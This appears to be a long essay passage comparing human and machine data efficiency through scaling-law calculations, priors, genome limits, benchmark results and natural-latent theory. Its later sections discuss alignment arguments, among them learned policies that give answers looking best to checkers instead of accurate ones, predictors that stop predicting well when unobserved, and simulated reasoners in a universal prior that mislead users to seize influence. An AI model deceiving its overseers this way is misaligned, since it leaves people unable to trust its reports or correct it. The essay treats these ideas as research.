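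The last part of the argument is that the brain may be much larger than current networks, and larger networks usually need less data to reach the same performance. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, and one of the largest language models is rumoured to have 10 trillion weights. If a synapse corresponds to a weight, which is very uncertain, the brain is 15 times larger. The computer in many Tesla cars has room for about 32 billion weights, so by the same count the brain is nearly 5,000 times larger than any network that fits on it. The essay's conclusion is that machines could close most of the gap with methods researchers already know, but would need much more computation.

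### Byrnes's replies

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about computation. He thinks researchers haven't yet discovered how the brain learns, and that once they do, a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train a system with human abilities. In reply to the essay, he accepts that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving practice with everything Waymo's cars have recorded. But he says no existing general learning algorithm would learn to drive in 30 hours, even if it first spent the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books. If one could, he argues, companies would have taken that much easier route.

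The essay's author answers that such a system might be too large to fit in a car, and estimates a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 would learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. That is still hundreds of times more driving than the teenager needs, so the author in effect concedes part of Byrnes's point.

Byrnes also questions whether imagined practice narrows the gap. AlphaZero, a chess and Go program, trained on about 40 million games against itself. Even if it were shown to need only 100 real games to learn the rules and could imagine the rest, Byrnes would still ask about the 40 million. A person replaying a memory usually isn't attending to anything else, so replay takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to understand how people learn so quickly. But imagined practice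 still reduces the amount of real data needed, which helps an engineer who has plenty of computers and few recordings.

His strongest reply concerns the senses. By his rough estimate, more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people who are blind from birth, and people who are deafblind, are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except where a task directly requires the missing sense. If the sheer volume of visual data explained human learning, losing it should do far more damage. Patel uses the same argument, and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. (That depends on their upbringing, since a child of fluent signers is surrounded by language too.)

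This largely defeats the claim that a child's 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits make up for trillions of words, but it does not show that experience beyond language is unimportant. A deafblind child still learns, by touching and moving objects, that they persist, have edges and resist a push. The child also chooses what to explore, whereas a language model does not choose its text during the main phase of training. A few well-chosen actions might teach more about objects than many hours of video.

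The human advantage that remains after these corrections could come from better priors or a better learning algorithm, and the two are hard to separate. Two ideal Bayesian learners with the same data can differ only in their priors, so a better algorithm for learning from fixed data must either imply a better prior or come closer to the correct posterior.

### How much data a larger model could save

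Patel accepts that larger models learn from less data but argues that this cannot explain the human advantage. Even an infinitely large model, on Patel's calculation, would need only about ten times less data to reach the same loss. The calculation uses a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 paper on Chinchilla, a language model:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average log loss on new text, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and the other letters are constants estimated from experiments. The second term is the loss due to limited model size, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

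Training takes computation roughly in proportion to N × D. With a fixed amount to spend, the best choice is the one where a 1% increase in N reduces the loss as much as a 1% increase in D. That gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

so the size term is β/α times the data term. Making N infinite removes the size term. The data term can then grow to 1 + β/α times its old value without raising the total loss, which means that D can shrink by a factor of

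(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The factor is 8.5 with the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a graph and found that these exponents fitted them badly. The original team had rounded the numbers, and their fitting procedure had stopped too early. The corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a factor of 7.1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) accepts that correction and finds that the original advice on dividing computation between model size and data is robust.

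The formula assumes that size and data affect the loss independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that they don't, and that the formula goes wrong when a model is very large for its data or very small. Their version raises the sum of the last two terms to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

Keeping the loss the same still means keeping the sum in brackets the same, so the expression for the saving does not change, although the fitted exponents do.

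| Fit | α | β | Largest saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, public results | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own models | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

Patel's estimate of "about ten" is therefore slightly too high. A model only as large as the brain would save less, because with the corrected exponents, 15 times as many weights would cut the data needed by a factor of 3.9.

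The result depends on starting from the best balance of size and data. Developers often train a small model on far more data than that because a small model is cheaper to run. For a model trained on 100 times the balanced amount, the corrected formula implies that making it infinitely large would cut the data needed about 180-fold. Much of this reduction comes from data that a larger model would not have needed, and 180 is still small compared with the ratio of 150,000.

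A more serious problem is that the formula describes loss on predicting text, which language models from 2022 already did better than people. A child who has heard 100 million words understands a great deal but would be poor at guessing the next word of a web page, so equal loss is the wrong standard for comparing children with language models. The formula also describes one training method, and others could have different constants.

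Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how much better training methods could improve a model given only 200 million tokens, which is also Patel's estimate for a person. With the usual method, models soon overfitted when the data was repeated too often or the model was enlarged. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay, which acts roughly like a narrower Gaussian prior on the weights. Averaging several separately trained models helped further. They estimate that with unlimited computation, the combined method matches the usual one with 5.17 times less data. In further training on mathematical text, their approach did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual method did with 73 billion.

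These gains come from a tighter prior and from averaging, as Bayesian theory would suggest, and involve no assumptions about objects or agents. But even with them, training on a lifetime's words worked only as well as ordinary training on about a billion tokens, and Llama 3 used 15,000 times that many tokens. The estimate already allows for infinitely large models, so multiplying it by the sevenfold saving from size would count that saving twice.

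Progress so far has also depended heavily on better text. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, a follow-up experiment from September 2026, combined training methods and text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computation needed to reach a given performance 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. The experiment supports Patel's general picture, but it used small models and measured computation, so it doesn't show how much less data the newer methods need.

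### What the genome could supply

People might start with priors that evolution acquired over hundreds of millions of years, but the genome limits how much evolution could pass on. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four kinds, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes counts a whole byte for each pair.) The genome can therefore hold at most one bit for every 25,000 synapses, and only part of it concerns the brain, so evolution cannot have stored the equivalent of a trained network's weights there.

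The genome could easily have stored a structural prior. The 4,000-bit description of objects from the earlier example would take up less than a millionth of it. Even the 1–2% of the genome that codes for proteins has room for at least 60 million bits.

Nor does a small genome mean a small saving in data. By the mixture bound, a learner with a universal prior loses at most about 6 billion bits more than one that starts with everything the genome describes. At four bits per token, that is the information in only 1.5 billion tokens. But if the inherited knowledge improves each prediction by just 0.01 bits, the first learner needs 600 billion tokens to make up the difference. The ceiling applies to the length of the description, and a short description can save a great deal of data if learners would otherwise discover it slowly. (The bound takes for granted the cell that reads the genome, much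 as it takes for granted the computer that runs a program.)

Patel thinks evolution mainly found good settings for learning and good objectives, and credits the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone with the view that the objectives matter more. Curiosity is a plausible example of such an objective. Agent57, an earlier game-playing system with rewards for novelty, beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games, including some on which agents without such rewards had failed. Byrnes doubts that innate rewards explain much of the human advantage. Innate rewards would also work differently from a prior, because an infant that enjoys novelty gets more informative data whatever it believed beforehand.

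### Learning a new task afterwards

A learner can need a very different amount of data to acquire its prior than to learn a new task afterwards, so a comparison of human and machine drivers depends on which data one counts. Patel argues that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as training. Those years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software, which at 30 miles an hour would take 333 million hours, or about 3,600 times as long. The 200 million miles that the essay gives for Waymo's cars would take only about 70 times as long, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Both companies might have reached their present performance with fewer miles.

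Patel's better argument is that AI systems remain inefficient after they have acquired a prior. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, yet AI companies pay hundreds of experts for examples of a single professional skill, and then have the model attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. This is hard to explain as catching up with evolution or childhood. The argument is less useful for measuring the inefficiency, because companies may buy far more data to make a product reliable than a model needs to learn the skill.

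The essay points to the opposite case, in which a language model reads the documentation for unfamiliar software once and then uses the software correctly. The model's weights do not change, and it learns only from the text in its context. Both observations can be true if models learn quickly within a single task but slowly when training has to store a skill in their weights.

The best recent measurement of learning within a task comes from *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark of games on which leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model could finish nearly all of a non-public set of games. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. The human players were members of the public with no special experience of puzzles.

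The result depends on what the model can carry forward from earlier steps. Its best score was 62.7% when it kept only its own written notes, and 99.9% when it also kept its hidden reasoning. The human standard had also become easier to beat. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a change from the second-best player on each level to the median player. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn.

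Even so, this is direct evidence that a language model, after enormous training, can learn a new game with no more experience of it than a person needs. Astra kept notes, in a shorthand it made up during play, on where objects were, how they affected one another and which actions to take next. It had no built-in vocabulary of objects and rules like the one EMPA's designers had to write by hand, although the text it learned from presumably described objects and games in great detail.

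## Equal predictions and different internal concepts

A designer may want a learner to have the concepts of objects and agents even if they don't reduce the amount of data it needs. For example, a designer who wants a robot to avoid hurting people needs the robot to have an internal representation of a person, and needs to know where in the robot that representation is. Log loss does not measure whether a learner has such a representation, because two learners can have the same loss on every observation and have no internal concepts in common.

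### A die with and without a bias

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use rolls of a die of unknown bias as an example. A learner can model these rolls with a hidden variable for the bias, meaning the probability of each face. Suppose it starts with every combination of probabilities equally likely and updates after each roll. Another learner has no such variable. It counts how often each face has come up, and after k sixes in n rolls it gives the next six a probability of

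(k + 1) / (n + 6)

After 30 sixes in 100 rolls, both learners give a probability of 31/106, or 29.2%, for a six on the next roll. Their predictions also match after any other series of rolls, because averaging the first learner's predictions over its posterior gives exactly this formula.

More rolls therefore cannot change the relative probability of the two models. If a broad prior favours the counting rule by 1,000 to 1, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 after a million rolls. A prior usually affects predictions less as data accumulate, but it permanently affects the choice between models that predict equally well. Similarly, a model learned from a broad prior can predict a video very well without having a variable that represents "object" or "agent".

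The difference matters when someone asks about the hidden variable. Suppose three independent sources, each right 80% of the time, all assert a claim that had a 50% chance of being true beforehand. The claim is then 98% likely to be true, and there is a 79% chance that a fourth such source will assert it. A learner that only imitates sources can predict the 79% exactly without representing whether the claim is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes building that variable into the predictor, which treats each statement in the training text as something a source asserted and the statement's truth as a hidden fact that helps explain what several sources wrote. The argument that training will then favour explanation over imitation depends partly on assumptions about these shared causes.

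### Christiano's argument about the wrong prior

In 2020 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the prior of a neural network is a safety problem. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that he calls it the wrong prior because it fails to capture people's beliefs. With this prior, networks need more data and can generalise in ways people would not endorse.

Suppose people train a network on questions whose answers they can check, then ask it questions they cannot check. The network could learn a policy of giving the most accurate answer, or one of giving the answer that will look best to the people checking. If the two policies agree on all the training questions, which one it learns depends on the prior. Christiano argues that the second policy may be much simpler, because it deals only with information that people can verify. If it took 50 fewer bits to describe, a prior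 based on description length would favour it by about 10¹⁵ to 1.

A learner with a poor prior can also find a better one among its own hypotheses. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) illustrates this with a version of Python in which the programmer must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. A 500-letter program would take 5,000 letters. But the programmer can put the ordinary program in quotation marks and run it with the "exec" command, which adds only about 40 letters. Most of the shortest programs therefore use ordinary Python indirectly, and any safety features of the outer language no longer protect the user.

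Defenders of broad priors count the ability to adopt a better prior as a strength, since it is how a universal learner could acquire a vocabulary of objects. But once the learner has adopted a better prior, that prior, which nobody chose, determines how it generalises. Christiano expects the simplest good priors to be goal-directed processes that try to predict well. Some might predict well only as a means to another goal, and might stop predicting well when nobody can check their predictions.

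The argument is right about what could happen, but how likely that is depends on the relative lengths of these descriptions in real networks, which nobody knows how to measure.

### Reasoners inside the universal prior

Christiano had made a more extreme argument about Solomonoff's prior in 2016. Some short programs simulate a whole universe with simple laws. The prior doesn't penalize running time, so these programs can run long enough that intelligent life may appear. If the inhabitants worked out which part of their universe served as the program's output, they could control that output. They could use it to predict our observations accurately until we faced an important decision, and then give a false prediction that led us to do what they wanted.

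Xu estimates how long such a program would be, presenting all the numbers as guesses. The rules of Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours), a starting pattern and a way of reading the output might take 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. By the time anyone used the universal prior for an important decision, the data would contain perhaps a million bytes, which leaves plenty of room for a more elaborate universe. If the inhabitants cared about only one world in a million to a billion, and one decision in a thousand, concentrating on those would also be worth 30 to 40 bits.

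*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) replies that a hidden agenda makes a theory longer, and ten extra bits of instructions reduce the theory's prior probability by a factor of 1,024. Planning a takeover would also make its predictions less precise. Xu's post answers the point about length by arguing that the agenda arises from the simulated laws, much as people's plans arise from physics, so nobody has to write it into the program. The point about precision is stronger for a learner with limited capacity than for the universal learner, whose capacity is unlimited.

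The bound on total log loss gives some protection, because the simulated reasoners lose influence when they make false predictions. If they give the true outcome a probability of 1/1,024 and an accurate rival gives it a probability of 1, their odds relative to that rival fall by a factor of 1,024. But they may need only one false prediction, and they lose no influence if nobody ever observes the outcome.

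Wyeth (2025) used to reject the argument, but in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* he considers it not obviously flawed. The universal prior does not assume that the learner is a physical thing inside the world it predicts. An accurate theory of our universe must therefore use bits to specify where the observations come from, which could be a robot's camera or the inside of a star. Simulators who care only about decision-makers get much of this information without extra bits. However, their universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the further difficulty that the universal prior is uncomputable, so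 reasoners inside a program cannot calculate it or exactly simulate anyone who uses it.

One commenter on Wyeth's post proposes limiting the length and running time of programs, which would still bound the loss relative to any efficient predictor. Another replies that the time limit would probably exclude an exact simulation of our universe. The search might then find an efficient general learner with its own prior, which raises Christiano's 2020 concern again. That concern is more relevant to trained networks, since none of them could simulate a universe.

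### Learning the prior people would use

Christiano proposed training machines with the prior that people would use. Suppose the training data are forecasts from past years and the new questions are about coming years. People consider a text Z that sets out background assumptions, such as how to extrapolate trends. They judge how plausible Z is before seeing the data, and how probable each past answer y to a question x would be if Z were true. The method looks for the text that minimises

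−log₂ P(Z) − sum of log₂ P(y | x, Z)

Suppose text A loses 20 bits for implausibility and 0.8 bits on each of 1,000 past answers, for a total of 820 bits. Text B loses 60 bits for implausibility and 0.7 bits per answer, for a total of 760, so it is preferred because it loses fewer bits. No person has to read all the data, because each judgement concerns one text or one question, and networks can learn to imitate the judgements.

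People then use the chosen text to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a network learns to answer the rest as they would. The network only has to generalise from that sample to other questions of the same kind, while people use their judgement to generalise from the past to the future.

The difficulty is the size of Z. A few pages would limit the system to roughly human performance. A text as large as a library could do better, but people would need other models to help them use it, and those models would have priors of their own. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano later concluded that Z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network it was meant to replace. Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, thought Z would probably end up being the network's weights. People would then have to judge the plausibility of a set of weights, which critics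 of weight priors say nobody can do. Beth Barnes, who also worked on the idea, thought it was the right sort of direction but knew of no version that seemed likely to work.

### Adding a property to the prior

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, gives a simpler reply. If the world has a property that matters for learning, designers can add that property to a broad prior. This works well for predictions, because mixing the broad prior half-and-half with one that has the property adds at most one bit to the loss. It also helps with concepts, because if two models predict equally well, data never removes the extra prior weight given to one of them. Kosoy responds to the simulated reasoners in this way, using hypotheses about the physical world rather than about the learner's observations. This removes much of the simulators' advantage in description length.

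But designers must be able to state the property, and the learner must use it as they intended. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* warns that training may find other uses for a flexible structure, even if designers have assigned meanings to its parts. The post cites convolutional networks as a success. Their shared filters apply the same calculation everywhere, whatever they learn to detect. But nothing makes a set of 32 numbers labelled "goal" represent a goal. If training rewards only good predictions, the numbers might encode speed instead.

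Asking the system what it believes has a similar problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the one the system considers most probable. Developers cannot see the beliefs of an uninterpretable system, so they can only reward answers they judge to be true. If the system is capable and well-informed enough, its honest answers will be true. But rewarding true answers does not necessarily make it honest, because on every question the developers judge correctly, it would get the same reward for reporting what they believe.

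### When concepts must translate

The natural-abstraction hypothesis offers a more optimistic reply, that different learners in the same world tend to arrive at similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when one learner's hidden variable must be a function of another's. They divide the data into parts, such as the first and second 500 rolls of the die, and define two conditions:

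- Mediation: once the variable is known, the parts are independent.
- Redundancy: each part is enough to determine the variable.

They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The die's bias comes close to being one, because the rolls are independent given the bias, and 500 rolls of a fair die give an estimate of the chance of a six with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points.

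Suppose Alice has a natural latent, and Bob makes the same predictions using any variable that meets the mediation condition. Bob's variable must capture everything the two halves of the data have in common. That includes Alice's variable, which can be read from either half, so Bob's variable determines Alice's. The theorem also tolerates small errors. For example, suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Given one batch, the average uncertainty about the other's result is 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

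An agent's goal can also qualify. The earlier dot steps towards its goal with probability 0.85. If the goal lies in one of four directions, identifying it takes two bits. Seeing one step leaves an average uncertainty of 0.85 bits, and seeing five leaves 0.05. Any variable in another learner that explains the connection between two stretches of five steps determines the goal to within about 0.1 bits.

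In a video of a ball, the ball's colour and shape are better candidates for natural latents than its position. The ball's position in one frame helps predict its position in the next, but the later frame does not reveal exactly where the ball was, so position fails the redundancy condition. Over frames far enough apart, the old position may no longer help predict the new one, while colour and shape persist.

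The theorem guarantees little about a learner that simply memorised the first 500 rolls. The rolls themselves count as a mediating variable, because once they are known, nothing about them is left to explain. For such a learner, the theorem shows only that someone could calculate the bias from the rolls, which is obvious without it. Even when a translation between two learners' variables exists, it may be hard to find.

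Limited memory makes a system more likely to represent a useful concept. Storing 500 die rolls takes about 1,290 bits, while storing the number of times each face came up takes 38 bits and is just as useful for predicting the next 500 rolls. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited memory to represent natural latents, but they offer this as an intuition, not a proof.

### Evidence from people and networks

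Children's speed at learning words is some of the best evidence for shared concepts. Five yes-or-no examples provide at most five bits, enough to choose among 32 candidate meanings, but there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible yes-or-no functions of just 10 binary inputs. A child who learns a word from a handful of examples must already have narrowed down the possible meanings. Wentworth and Lorell also cite work that found human-interpretable features inside language models, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues that suggests different networks converge on similar representations. This supports the hypothesis, but people wrote the text and took the photographs used to train most large networks, so some of the similarity may come from the data.

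In the 2026 experiments on slots, DINOv2 had learned something about objects without slots, but slots still helped small answering networks handle new combinations of properties. This suggests that dense features contain the information about each object but do not separate it cleanly.

The evidence about agents is weaker. GPT-6 Astra's notes on *ARC-AGI-3* do not show how the model represents objects internally, or whether it has a separate variable for another agent's goal. Even if a classifier could decode such a goal from a network's activity, the network might not use that information. The same doubt applies to TabPFN's causal graphs.

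Prediction tests alone cannot settle this. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that standard testing is not enough to assure safety because how a model generalises depends on its internal structure. A more direct test would change the supposed variable inside the network. For example, researchers could show a network a dot heading north, replace the activity that seems to encode "north" with the activity for "east", and check whether the network now predicts steps to the east while its other predictions stay the same. None of the experiments on slots, tables or games ran this kind of test on goals.
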